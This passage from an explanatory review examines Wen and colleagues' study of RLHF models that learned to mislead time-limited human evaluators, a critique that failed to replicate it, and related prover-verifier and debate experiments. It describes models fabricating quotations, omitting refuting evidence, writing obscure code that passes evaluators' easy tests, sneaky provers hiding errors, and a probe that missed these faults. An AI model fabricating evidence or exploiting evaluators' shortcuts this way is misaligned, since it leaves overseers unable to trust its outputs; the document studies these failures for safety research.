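Wen and colleagues' opening figure shows that in the Chatbot Arena setting, approval rose by 9.4 points and evaluation error by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were wrong but accepted therefore rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in approval.

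The same calculation for the other two settings depends on how much correctness changed. If it did not change, the accepted-error share rose by 10.8 points with the task-specific reward model and by about 14.4 points for code. Each point of improvement in correctness would lower these figures by half a point. People who relied on these evaluators would therefore have let through more wrong outputs in absolute terms.

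The readers' error rate of 58.5% is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin to choose between the two possible verdicts. If about half of the model's answers were right, readers approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. A general increase in trust can't explain this, since approving every answer would also have produced an error rate of about 50%. Chance may account for some of the excess, because the standard error with 250 verdicts is about 3 points, and the weighting increases it.

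Even before reinforcement learning, however, the readers were wrong more than 40% of the time, so they could only just tell right answers from wrong ones. The programmers' initial error rate was lower, at 31.3%.

After the model was trained on human feedback, readers also labelled more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. Programmers' increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. The programmers' confidence levels are weak evidence either way because of how they were paid.

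### Unusual evaluators or less effort

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models to check whether a few unusually gullible people could have produced the result. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the Arena reward model and 90% for code. The researchers then ran a paired t-test, which calculates how likely differences at least this large would be if the average change were zero. The p-values were 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049 respectively. The effect was common among evaluators, but the result for code only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from ten people.

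The evaluators also put in no less effort after the model was trained. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, averaging 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. These figures rule out laziness as an explanation. But readers ran out of time and programmers used more than 90% of theirs, so people with longer to check might have found more of the errors.

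### A misleading argument

Wen and colleagues looked through the outputs and the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. One question is about moving funds to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The right answer is that this could improve publications overall, but the model answered both before and after training that it would give publishers more money.

Before training, the model argued in general terms that publishers could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. This makes little sense, because open access removes those subscriptions. After training, the model presented what looked like two quotations from the passage. According to the first, a 2006 study calculated that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one. The second gave a similar estimate for Australia. The evaluator agreed with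 the answer and wrote that the "statement and statistics in the article" supported it.

Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The argument would fail even if the figures were genuine, because they describe benefits to whole economies, not publishers' income. An attentive reader could have noticed this without looking at the passage. The evaluator, who had three minutes to search a long text, seems to have accepted precise numbers in quotation marks as proof.

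The model made up evidence before training too, but often so badly that readers could tell it was irrelevant. After training, its evidence fitted the chosen answer better and its arguments were more consistent. In one example, the starting model claimed that robots were neutral towards humans because someone had programmed them to be "kind and helpful", and the evaluator spotted the contradiction. The trained model defended the same wrong answer with a quotation about how regular and predictable the machines were, and the evaluator found the argument logical.

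Omitting evidence could also help the trained model persuade evaluators. One question asked for an example of a character's schizophrenic tendencies, and the right answer was that he mistook an old faucet for a radium pistol. The model argued for the other answer and never mentioned the pistol. The evaluator took this omission as evidence that the pistol was the wrong answer, and so relied more on the model's argument than on the passage.

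These hand-picked examples make the measured effect easier to understand, because only the arguments could change on the matched questions. They don't show how common each pattern was.

### A program that passed the evaluator's tests

In one programming problem, the program is given a text of letters, underscores and parentheses. It must output the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them. The starting model's program reads the first line of input as the text, although that line contains only the text's length. It failed the first test an evaluator wrote, and it fails all the APPS tests.

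The trained model's program reads the input properly and goes through the text one character at a time, counting letters. When it reaches an underscore, it treats the letters it has just counted as a word outside the parentheses, even if they are inside. When it reaches a parenthesis of either kind, it treats them as a single word inside. A few made-up inputs show what happens:

| Text | Right output | Program's output |
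|---|---|---|
| hello_(bye) | 5 1 | 5 1 |
| hello_(bye_now) | 5 2 | 5 1 |
| hello | 5 0 | 0 0 |

The program works on the first text because an underscore follows the outside word and the parentheses contain only one word. It fails on the second because it misses one of the two words inside the parentheses, and on the third because no underscore or parenthesis marks the end of the word. The program passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator was certain that it was correct, but the program passes only 26.8% of the APPS tests.

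The trained program in this example is still better than the original, which never worked. If that were typical, evaluators would have had some reason to approve more of the wrong programs. Wen and colleagues give pass rates for four pairs of wrong programs:

| Programming problem | Tests passed before training | Tests passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words in a text | 0.0% | 26.8% |
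| Using winter tyres | 34.2% | 44.7% |
| Rearranging parts of a list | 58.3% | 26.8% |
| Covering points with parallel lines | 58.1% | 32.6% |

The trained program is closer to working in the first two pairs and further from working in the other two. It passed all of the evaluators' own tests in all four pairs. The last two pairs show that a program can get worse and more convincing at the same time, but we can't tell from four selected cases how often this happened.

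Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people would write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for working on easy inputs, and evaluators then tried easy inputs. The programs would pass such tests even if the model had learned nothing about people. Evaluators would still accept wrong programs, but this would depend on their continuing to test inputs similar to those rewarded in training.

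The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one part of the job) and more independent paths through the code, a measure called cyclomatic complexity. In the list problem, the starting model had put its central check into a helper function, where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model used nested loops and conditions instead, so evaluators relied on writing tests, which missed the errors. The reward depended only on whether programs passed two tests, so training cannot have favoured obscure code for its own sake. The obscurity must have been a side effect of something else that helped programs pass or that the training setup encouraged.

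Evaluators also tended to look for lines that could crash on unusual inputs, such as one that reads an item past the end of a list. The starting model often made this kind of mistake, but the trained model made it less often, so this shortcut stopped working.

### Training on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make outputs more convincing regardless of the reward, so Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on R*. The question-answering model received a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only if its program passed all the APPS tests. Evaluators then judged the outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

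Correctness rose in both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than it had with the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit people's weaknesses because of flaws in R_train. They also take the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked.

The programming result is more informative than the question-answering result because both of its rewards consisted of tests and differed mainly in whether a program had to pass two easy ones or the full set. Incomplete checking is therefore a likely cause of the extra mistakes. Programmers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

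For the questions, the control made the reward accurate but also stopped rewarding the arguments. The arguments therefore remained unconvincing, and many readers answered "unsure", which counts as a rejection. So the low false positive rate may reflect weak arguments more than honest ones. Rewarding correct answers with good arguments would have been a closer comparison, but nobody has a practical and accurate way to score arguments.

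### A probe that missed these errors

A probe might detect errors that people can't see. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used one to detect the sleeper agent, the model that Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code in response to a trigger.

The method for building the probe needs very little data. It starts with two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting one text's activations from the other's, at a middle layer of the model, gives a direction. The probe scores each new output by how far its activations lie along that direction.

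Such probes are usually measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad output a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent. Wen and colleagues tried to improve on it by replacing the simple direction with a small neural network, then searched over layers and training settings and reported the best result they found. That result was still little better than chance on the model they had trained with RLHF.

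Picking the best of many settings gave the probe an advantage, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its failure. Wen and colleagues conclude that a method's success at detecting intended sophistry does not show whether it will detect unintended sophistry. Their conclusion is a good reason for caution about detectors tested only on models with planted faults.

The result is weaker evidence about what the trained model "knows". The sleeper agent writes bad code in response to a trigger, which a probe can detect. A model that writes a faulty program because it can't solve the problem may have no internal sign that the program is faulty. In that case, the probe would have failed because the model didn't know its program was wrong, and there was no hidden intention to detect. Alternatively, the model may represent its errors in a way that another probe would detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish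 these explanations.

### Small models and hurried evaluators

The evidence for code comes from ten programmers, so one or two different people could have moved its p-value across the significance threshold. The significance tests also account only for variation among evaluators, not between training runs, and reinforcement learning can give different results each time it is run.

Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or compare evaluators with different skill levels, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Expert reviewers with an hour per program might catch most of these errors. But many real ratings come from people less careful than the study's evaluators. Wen and colleagues point out that public feedback often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend about a minute on a response.

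The models are a larger obstacle to applying the results today. Both have 7 billion parameters, and the question-answering model was hardly more accurate than random guessing. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but it could also write better arguments for its remaining mistakes. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, because it compared models before and after training but didn't compare models of different ability.

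Evaluators also had to call each output right or wrong. They could not record that a program was nearly right, or that an argument was weak although its conclusion was true. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit. Raters in ordinary RLHF usually compare two responses to the same prompt. Seeing a better answer next to a polished but wrong one might help them notice the mistake, or they might still prefer the wrong answer because of its polish. The study did not test side-by-side comparison, since it measured how often people accept a single output.

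## The failed replication and the authors' reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll write in their critique, published in the ICLR conference's 2026 blog track, that they had found the experiment convincing and wanted to extend it by using AI feedback in place of human feedback. They first ran the released code for question answering with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and it reproduced the published pattern of training reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But a trained model would give the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time, and this persisted over several runs.

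They then tested the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released, and it answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions. The original team had not known this.

A bias like that limits how accurate a model can be. Suppose the right answer is "A" for half the questions and "B" for the other half. A model that answers "B" 88.5% of the time answers "A" to at most 11.5 of every 100 questions, so it misses at least 38.5 of the 50 whose answer is "A". Its accuracy cannot exceed 61.5%. At 98%, the limit is 52%. Accuracy that stays near 50% during training may therefore mean that the model was giving almost the same answer whatever the question. But the 98% figure comes from new training runs, and the original evaluators may have seen a model with a weaker bias.

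People did accept more of the wrong answers after the model was trained. The critique is about why the arguments became more convincing, and whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

The letter habit led Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to read the training code closely. They found that it gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, so the policy usually received about a tenth of the text. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at once, but that is 8.5 times the limit in the code. Llama 3.1, which can process 128,000 tokens, came out a couple of months before the paper did.

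To find out how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and cut versions of each story, along with the question and its two answers. They asked it to choose the correct answer based on the full story, then assess whether the cut version contained enough to reach that answer "unambiguously". GPT-4o rated the cut version insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, a separate set for checking progress.

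GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story 95% of the time on the training questions and 92% on the validation questions, so it was competent at the task. However, it applied a strict standard. A passage that doesn't settle a question may still make one answer more likely, and some wrong answers look implausible even without reading the story. The true share of questions on which the policy could only guess is therefore probably somewhat lower than 86%.

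Taken at face value, the estimate leaves very little to learn. A policy that got every answerable validation question right and guessed on the rest would reach

13.6% + 86.4% / 2 = 56.8%

The starting model was already about 52% accurate. Even perfect training could then have added only about five points, while the arguments could improve a great deal. Theory predicts the most misleading output in this situation. The missing text may also explain why the model invented evidence both before and after training, since it couldn't quote a relevant page it hadn't seen.

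### A reward model that never saw the story

The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two answers, and the policy's choice with its argument, but no part of the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the story. Such a model can score an argument on its coherence and an answer on its plausibility, but it cannot check whether a quotation appears in the story.

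Wen, the first author, told the critics that this followed earlier work. The task-specific reward model was trained on verdicts collected by Khan and colleagues, whose human judges did not have the whole story either. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll answer that those judges had other help. In some conditions, two models argued for opposite answers, and a tool marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. The new reward model had no such tool. If verified quotations had helped persuade Khan's judges, the reward model could have learned to favour quotations in general, and nothing would have stopped the policy from making them up. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has examined what the reward model responds to.

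A different problem with the Chatbot Arena reward model is that, in the experiment, it had to score answers about a document that was missing from its input. Arena users who ask about a document have to supply it, and the reward model is trained on the whole prompt, so it would normally have the document in its input. The omission weakens the claim that this was the most ordinary of the three settings.

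The critics are only partly right when they also say that the paper mentions none of this. A table in the appendix of Wen and colleagues lists the input at each stage of training. For the task-specific reward model, it lists the question, the answer options, and the answer with its argument, but not the passage, so a careful reader could have worked out that the reward model didn't see the passage. But the same table lists only the question and answer options as the policy's input, although the code also supplied the beginning of the story. A reader who knew that the task was reading comprehension would naturally have taken both entries as shorthand. The paper does not mention that the stories were cut, even though the cutting made most of the questions unanswerable for the policy.

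### Training again with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training for the Arena setting with several things changed:

- Both the policy and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion parameters, replaced Llama 2, which could not have read that much text.
- The policy had to reason first and give its answer at the end. In the original it gave the answer first and then defended it.
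- The reward model got a new prompt, close to the one Khan and colleagues had used for their judges.

They also had to retune the learning rate, the penalty on drift from the starting model, and other settings.

This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward rose. The policy's answers also became fairly balanced between "A" and "B". With the original setup, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

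The critique's appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70% for the same kind of run. A model choosing between two answers should not score as low as 36%, so many responses probably contained no usable answer. The critics report that early in training the policy sometimes reached its length limit before it finished reasoning. If so, part of the improvement came from learning to finish, and the rise from 49% is the safer figure.

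The rerun shows that reinforcement learning against a reward model can teach reading comprehension when both models have the text. It is a weaker test of ordinary preference training, because some of the changes do more than fix a fault. The new prompts describe an automatic checker that marks every quotation as verified or unverified, and they include instructions to the reward model not to rely on the unverified ones. Fabricated quotations were among the main tricks that fooled the original evaluators. Most people who rate a chatbot's answers have no such checker, so the corrected setup may be harder to exploit than the ratings that commercial developers collect.

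On the other hand, the policy's new prompt calls for an assertive tone and a focus on "clarity and persuasiveness", and accuracy still rose by 23 points.

### Restoring the missing context

The critics had changed several things at once, so they could not tell from this run which change had made the difference. They then ran an ablation, an experiment that alters one component and keeps the others the same. They cut the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts.

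Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. This is the clearest finding in the critique. But reward hacking, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll define here as training reward rising while accuracy falls, did not reappear.

| | Story cut, and hidden from the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Not run |
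| Llama 3.1, new prompts | Accuracy near chance, no hacking by the critics' definition | Reward rose, accuracy rose to 72% |

This result is hard to reconcile with their claim that the hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due to issues 1 and 2", meaning the context missing from the reward model and from the policy. In the lower row of the table, the hacking is absent even though both faults are present. The new model or the new prompts may have removed it before the story was restored. Showing that the missing context alone caused the hacking would require the experiment in the table's empty cell, but most of the stories are too long for Llama 2 to process.

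The critics did not separate the effect of the new model from that of the new prompts, partly because each full-story run occupied eight graphics processors for about three days. They argue that the original finding is fragile either way, since it may not hold for other models if the new model removed the hacking, or with slightly more realistic prompts if the new prompts did. Both are good reasons to doubt that the result is general, but this objection is different from the claim that missing context caused the result.

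How much the ablation disproves also depends on how hacking is defined. Wen and colleagues predicted that the policy would improve greatly on the training reward without improving on true correctness. They did not require correctness to fall, and in their own Arena setting it fell by only 1.8 points, which another training run might not have reproduced. The critics note that their reward curves show only that the training reward increased, and this seems to include the ablation. A rising reward with accuracy still at chance would fit the original hypothesis. Whether the arguments in that run also became better at fooling people is a separate question, which the critics did not test with human judges.

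### The original team's reply

The two groups discussed these points and did not agree. The conference version of the critique gives the original team's position in one sentence, but a longer version published online includes the team's own reply.

They say the design needed flawed supervision because they wanted to test whether RLHF with an imperfect reward leads a model to deceive human evaluators. They used an artificial reward for code and, for questions, two reward models trained on real and fallible human judgements. They describe the work as a model organism, a system built to have a certain problem so that researchers can study it. They did not prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if every hackable reward counted as intentional, so would every preference model and every automatic score such as ROUGE.

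They add that the flaws in the rewards differed from the weaknesses of the evaluators. For code, the reward was based on two easy tests, whereas the evaluators chose their own tests and could read the program. For questions, the reward model lacked the story that the evaluators had. The methods the policy learned from the flawed rewards therefore had to carry over to people, though nobody had designed them to.

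On realism, they say that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a hurried rater who cannot check a long article for every answer. They say they did not mean to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage, and that earlier research on supervising AI systems also used judges who knew less than the model. They add that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including trlx, which they used, and that OpenAI and Anthropic may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but many other companies may not. Finally, they describe intention as a spectrum. They still call their result unintended sophistry, but accept that other people may draw the line elsewhere. They think it would be useful to study how details such as truncation affect deception.

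The argument about hurried raters has some support in their own data. Before reinforcement learning, readers with the full passage did only slightly better than guessing, so a reward model without the full passage may imitate them reasonably well. But the argument justifies cutting the stories only for the reward model. Raters' haste is no reason to cut the policy's stories too, and a developer who wants a model to answer questions about documents has good reason to let it read them in full.

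The appeal to common practice is weaker. Software that can cut long inputs lets the user set the length limit, and the limit chosen here removed what the policy needed for most of the task. A small company might well make the same mistake, but it would probably notice that its model always gave the same letter.

The dispute mixes up two claims: that the misleading arguments were unintended, and that the training was standard. The first holds up fairly well. Nothing suggests the team wanted the policy to fabricate evidence, and if the cut stories were an oversight, their consequences were unintended. The second is much harder to defend for question answering. Wen and colleagues describe their methods in the paper as "standard, innocuous practices", but in their reply they call the flaws in the rewards part of the design. A model organism can be valuable evidence that a behavior is possible,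 but it does not show how often the behavior occurs in ordinary training. In April 2026, their abstract in the conference proceedings still described a "standard RLHF pipeline" and gave the original false positive figures.

### What the control trained on correctness implies

The models that Wen and colleagues trained directly on true correctness also bear on this dispute, because they became more accurate in both tasks.

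For question answering, that is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's estimate. If the control used the same cut stories, as seems likely, perfect training could have raised accuracy by only about five points. A rise of that size would be hard to detect, since the human evaluation of the control covered 160 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points. A much larger rise would need another explanation. The policy may have learned to spot wrong answers by their wording, without the story. GPT-4o's standard for enough information may have been too strict. Or the control may have had longer inputs than the main experiment. In the first two cases, the questions were easier to answer correctly than the critique suggests, but the control still wouldn't show that the setup could teach a model to read.

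The control also gives some support to the original interpretation. Accuracy improved when training rewarded correctness but not when it rewarded high scores from the reward model, presumably with the same truncated text. The policy's missing context therefore cannot fully explain why accuracy stagnated, and the reward must have contributed. This fits both the original claim that imperfect rewards cause the problem and the critics' complaint that these rewards were imperfect in an unusual way.

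The control is more informative about code, where the false positive rate rose far less than with the two-test reward. If the control had the same length limits, those limits alone cannot have made people accept many more wrong programs.

### Cut prompts in the programming task

Those limits were 384 tokens for the problem description and 384 for the program. To see how many descriptions fitted, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll added a marker to the end of each one, cut it to the limit and checked whether the marker was still there. They give the share that lost text as roughly 30% in one place and about 35% in another. The missing text always comes from the end, which can matter a great deal. For example, Wen and colleagues print a contest problem about selling cinema tickets whose last lines say what the program should output.

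The critics suggest two ways the token limits could have made programs harder to check. A policy that loses reward whenever its program is cut off may learn to write denser code. If the description is also cut off, the policy may write more complicated code to cover cases that the missing part might mention. Either effect would help explain why the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and would mean that some of the obscurity that misled evaluators came from the token limits.

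But even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits accounted for most of the effect in this task. Around two thirds of the descriptions were complete, and the starting model could solve about a third of the problems. The reward came from running the program, so it did not depend on a reward model with missing information. Above all, the simplest explanation for the result is that the reward and the evaluators both relied on easy tests, which would hold even without truncation.

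The critics did not retrain the programming model with longer token limits, so their explanation for the dense code remains a hypothesis. Part of it could be tested with the existing verdicts. If evaluators' false positive rate rose just as much on problems whose descriptions and solutions fit within 384 tokens, the limits are unlikely to be responsible. But the comparison would split about 100 matched wrong programs into two groups, so it could reveal only a large difference.

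The programming result has therefore lost the least to the critique. Its older weaknesses, such as the small number of evaluators, matter more.

### The human judgements nobody has repeated

The critics reran one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. They justify this with the paper's own theory, in which exploiting the reward model comes before misleading humans. They reason that if the policy no longer exploits the reward model, it cannot end up misleading people.

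That reasoning is sound for the failure in which accuracy stagnates while the reward rises, but it does not cover the errors that an improving model still makes. The corrected policy was wrong on 28% of questions, and rewarding both truth and polish can make a policy more accurate while making its remaining mistakes more convincing. Nobody measured the false positive rate again, so we don't know whether that happened.

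For a rough calculation, suppose that people had accepted the corrected policy's wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured in the Arena setting, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. These are matched rates, so they only approximate the rates for all wrong answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 51% | 28% |
| False positive rate (assumed) | 46.7% | 70.2% |
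| Accepted-error share | 23.8% | 19.7% |

Readers would be much more likely to accept any given wrong answer, yet they would accept fewer wrong answers overall. The false positive rate after training would have to reach 85% before the share of all answers that were wrong and accepted returned to its starting level. The rerun therefore makes it unlikely that training with the full story would lead readers to accept more errors in total, but it does not test the original paper's main measurement.

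In the Arena setting, the original result is still a valid observation about one faulty setup. People did accept more wrong answers from that model, but accuracy rose with the full story, which is good evidence that at least the stagnation in accuracy does not generalise to a policy that can read the text.

The result from the setting with the task-specific reward model is more uncertain. This setting produced the highest evaluation error rate, but it also has the most serious fault, because its reward model lacked the story during both training and scoring. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll see no reason why it would avoid the problems they found in the Arena setting, but they did not rerun it. A proper test would require training a new reward model with access to the stories, ideally on verdicts from people who, unlike Khan's judges, could read the stories too.

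No replication with human evaluators appears to have been published since the critique. The most useful replication would be fairly small. Readers limited to three minutes would see wrong answers that the corrected policy gave to the same questions before and after training, with the quotation checker switched off.

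## Other training experiments with human judges

Wen and colleagues compared rewards that imitate approval with rewards for true correctness. Other groups have trained or selected models for different goals, such as writing solutions that are easy to check, winning debates, or changing people's minds. Results from the groups that used human judges help separate the effect of rewarding approval from the effect of strongly optimising a model for any other goal.

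### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used PPO to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems. They based the reward only on whether the model's final number matched the known answer, not on human approval or the rest of the solution.

Accuracy rose a great deal. The solutions also grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right number.

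The researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions from before and after this training. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution, could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. The paper gives their accuracy only in graphs, but OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports "nearly twice as many errors".

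Evaluators can therefore make more mistakes even if nothing rewards the model for pleasing them. The reward depended only on the final number, so little besides a small penalty on drift kept the working readable. In any before-and-after comparison of a model trained with RLHF, some of the extra mistakes might come from reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also trained a control model on correctness, which helps to rule that out for their result.

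The error rate that doubled counts both wrong solutions that people accepted (false positives) and correct solutions that they rejected. When half the solutions are wrong, it is the average of the rates of these two mistakes. If it rose from 15% to 30%, for example, the false positive rate afterwards could be anything from 0% to 60%. People may well reject solutions they can't follow, so the extra errors could include many rejections of correct solutions.

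Two design details may have made the effect look larger than it was. The contractors judged whether the whole solution was valid, but the automatic grader checked only the final number. If the researchers scored verdicts against that grader, a contractor who rightly rejected a garbled derivation with the correct final number would have been marked wrong. The researchers also used only problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions. As a model improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong tend to be harder, and human accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably. But harder problems are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the text itself had become so hard to read.

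### A game between a prover and a verifier

Kirchner and colleagues wanted the prover, the model that writes the solutions, to become more accurate without losing legibility, which is how easily a limited evaluator can tell whether an output is correct. They added a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be right. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

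The prover plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. Both should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong. The sneaky prover's prompt asks for a subtle flaw. Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions, the verifier always accepts them, and no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong one.

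In each training round, the verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from the starting model and earlier provers. Then PPO trains the prover against that verifier. Both models start afresh each round, and only the verifier's training data changes, so each new verifier learns from solutions that fooled the previous one.

The main reward depends on the prover's role, on whether the solution is correct, and on V′, the verifier's score minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

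| Solution | Reward as helpful prover | Reward as sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, V′ above 0 | V′ | −V′ |
| Wrong, V′ above 0 | −V′ | V′ |
| Correct or wrong, V′ at or below 0 | −1 | −1 |

The researchers also tried two other rewards. The first gave a solution its verifier score if it suited the prover's role, and −2 otherwise. Training went worse with this reward, probably because the two provers settled into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky one without checking any mathematics. The second was the verifier's score alone, regardless of the prover's role or the answer, and is the closest of the three rewards to ordinary RLHF.

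With the main reward, the helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end they did as well as on the starting model's solutions. The contractors benefited even though only a small model checked solutions during training. OpenAI says the prover's accuracy rose half as much as it did with training for correctness alone.

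The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so she was 15 and her father was 75. Its multiplications were now right, so a reader checking only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

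In a pilot study, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over the rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues call the study potentially flawed. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their verdicts. The pilot also covered the version most like RLHF, in which the reward is based on the verifier's score alone, and found no significant change in human accuracy from round to round. Because this result comes from the same pilot, it is only weak evidence of how that version affects people.

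### Separating solving from explaining

The loss in accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were 60% accurate after the prover-verifier game and 80% accurate after training for correctness alone. If the game achieved half the gain of training for correctness alone, the starting model must have been right about 40% of the time.

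These figures allow a rough estimate of how many wrong solutions would get past the contractors in total. Suppose that they accepted 20% of wrong solutions at first, that this rate doubled with training for correctness alone, and that it stayed the same with the game:

| Model | Wrong solutions | False positive rate (assumed) | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 12% |
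| Trained for correctness alone | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Helpful prover | 40% | 20% | 8% |

On these assumptions, both kinds of training would reduce the number of accepted errors by the same amount, because the unreadable model has a higher false positive rate but is wrong less often. This reduction would be little help to someone who needs to know whether a particular solution is right.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the trade-off by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, argues for a wrong one. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained with a version of the ordinary game. Kim and Lee acknowledge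 that this last model could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its low score.

They did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge. Such a test would be useful because training could make the solver's mistakes more convincing, and only the verifier's improvement works against that. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of the problems. As they note in their proof, the faithful translator then does the same job as the sneaky one. The reward they used in practice penalizes convincing translations of wrong answers, but it penalizes unconvincing ones more. A translation that the verifier scores at or below average loses 2 points, while one above average loses at most about 1.7, because each is compared with only three others.

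### Judging one adviser or two

In the mathematics experiments, the model usually chose its own answer. Researchers can also assign a model an answer and measure how well it defends it. In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, and its answer is wrong half the time. The judge knows this rate but not whether the consultant's answer is right. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers.

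Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, compared consultancy and debate on QuALITY questions. The judges saw the models' arguments, with verified quotations marked, but not the story. In the final test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, each time with either a consultant or a debate. The baseline without arguments comes from a separate experiment, with 480 verdicts on 24 questions.

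| What people had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% |
| A consultant | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

The consultant helped on average, even though it argued for the wrong answer half the time. The 22% error rate includes both correct answers that people rejected and wrong answers that they accepted. People therefore accepted at most 44% of the consultant's wrong answers, and the rate was that high only if they never rejected a correct one.

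Khan and colleagues read the transcripts behind every mistaken verdict. In 74% of the mistakes with consultants, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the evidence against its answer. The consultant quoted passages that seemed to support the answer and left out the ones that refuted it, much as Wen's trained model left out the radium pistol. In debates, the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, which happened in 67% of mistakes.

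The researchers then varied how persuasive the models were without further training. They used best-of-n sampling, in which a language model picked the most persuasive of up to 32 candidate arguments. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than those arguing for right ones.

The judge for these trends was GPT-4-Turbo, which was far easier to mislead than the human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that it agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. It must therefore have accepted at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted all the right ones.

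In a small separate experiment, human judges gave 519 verdicts on debates and consultancies with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. As consultants, these models persuaded people less than GPT-4-Turbo had, and their debates led to less accurate verdicts. Both results fit the trends, but the models differed in more than persuasiveness and the questions were new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The two weaker models also did about equally well with human judges, although GPT-4-Turbo and other model judges had rated them far apart, so evidently people and models aren't always persuaded by the same things.

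### Training against a judge with and without an opponent

Arnesen and colleagues went beyond selection and trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to win, rewarding it according to the judge's confidence in its side at the end of the exchange. The only judge was a model, GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, including Khan's. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time.

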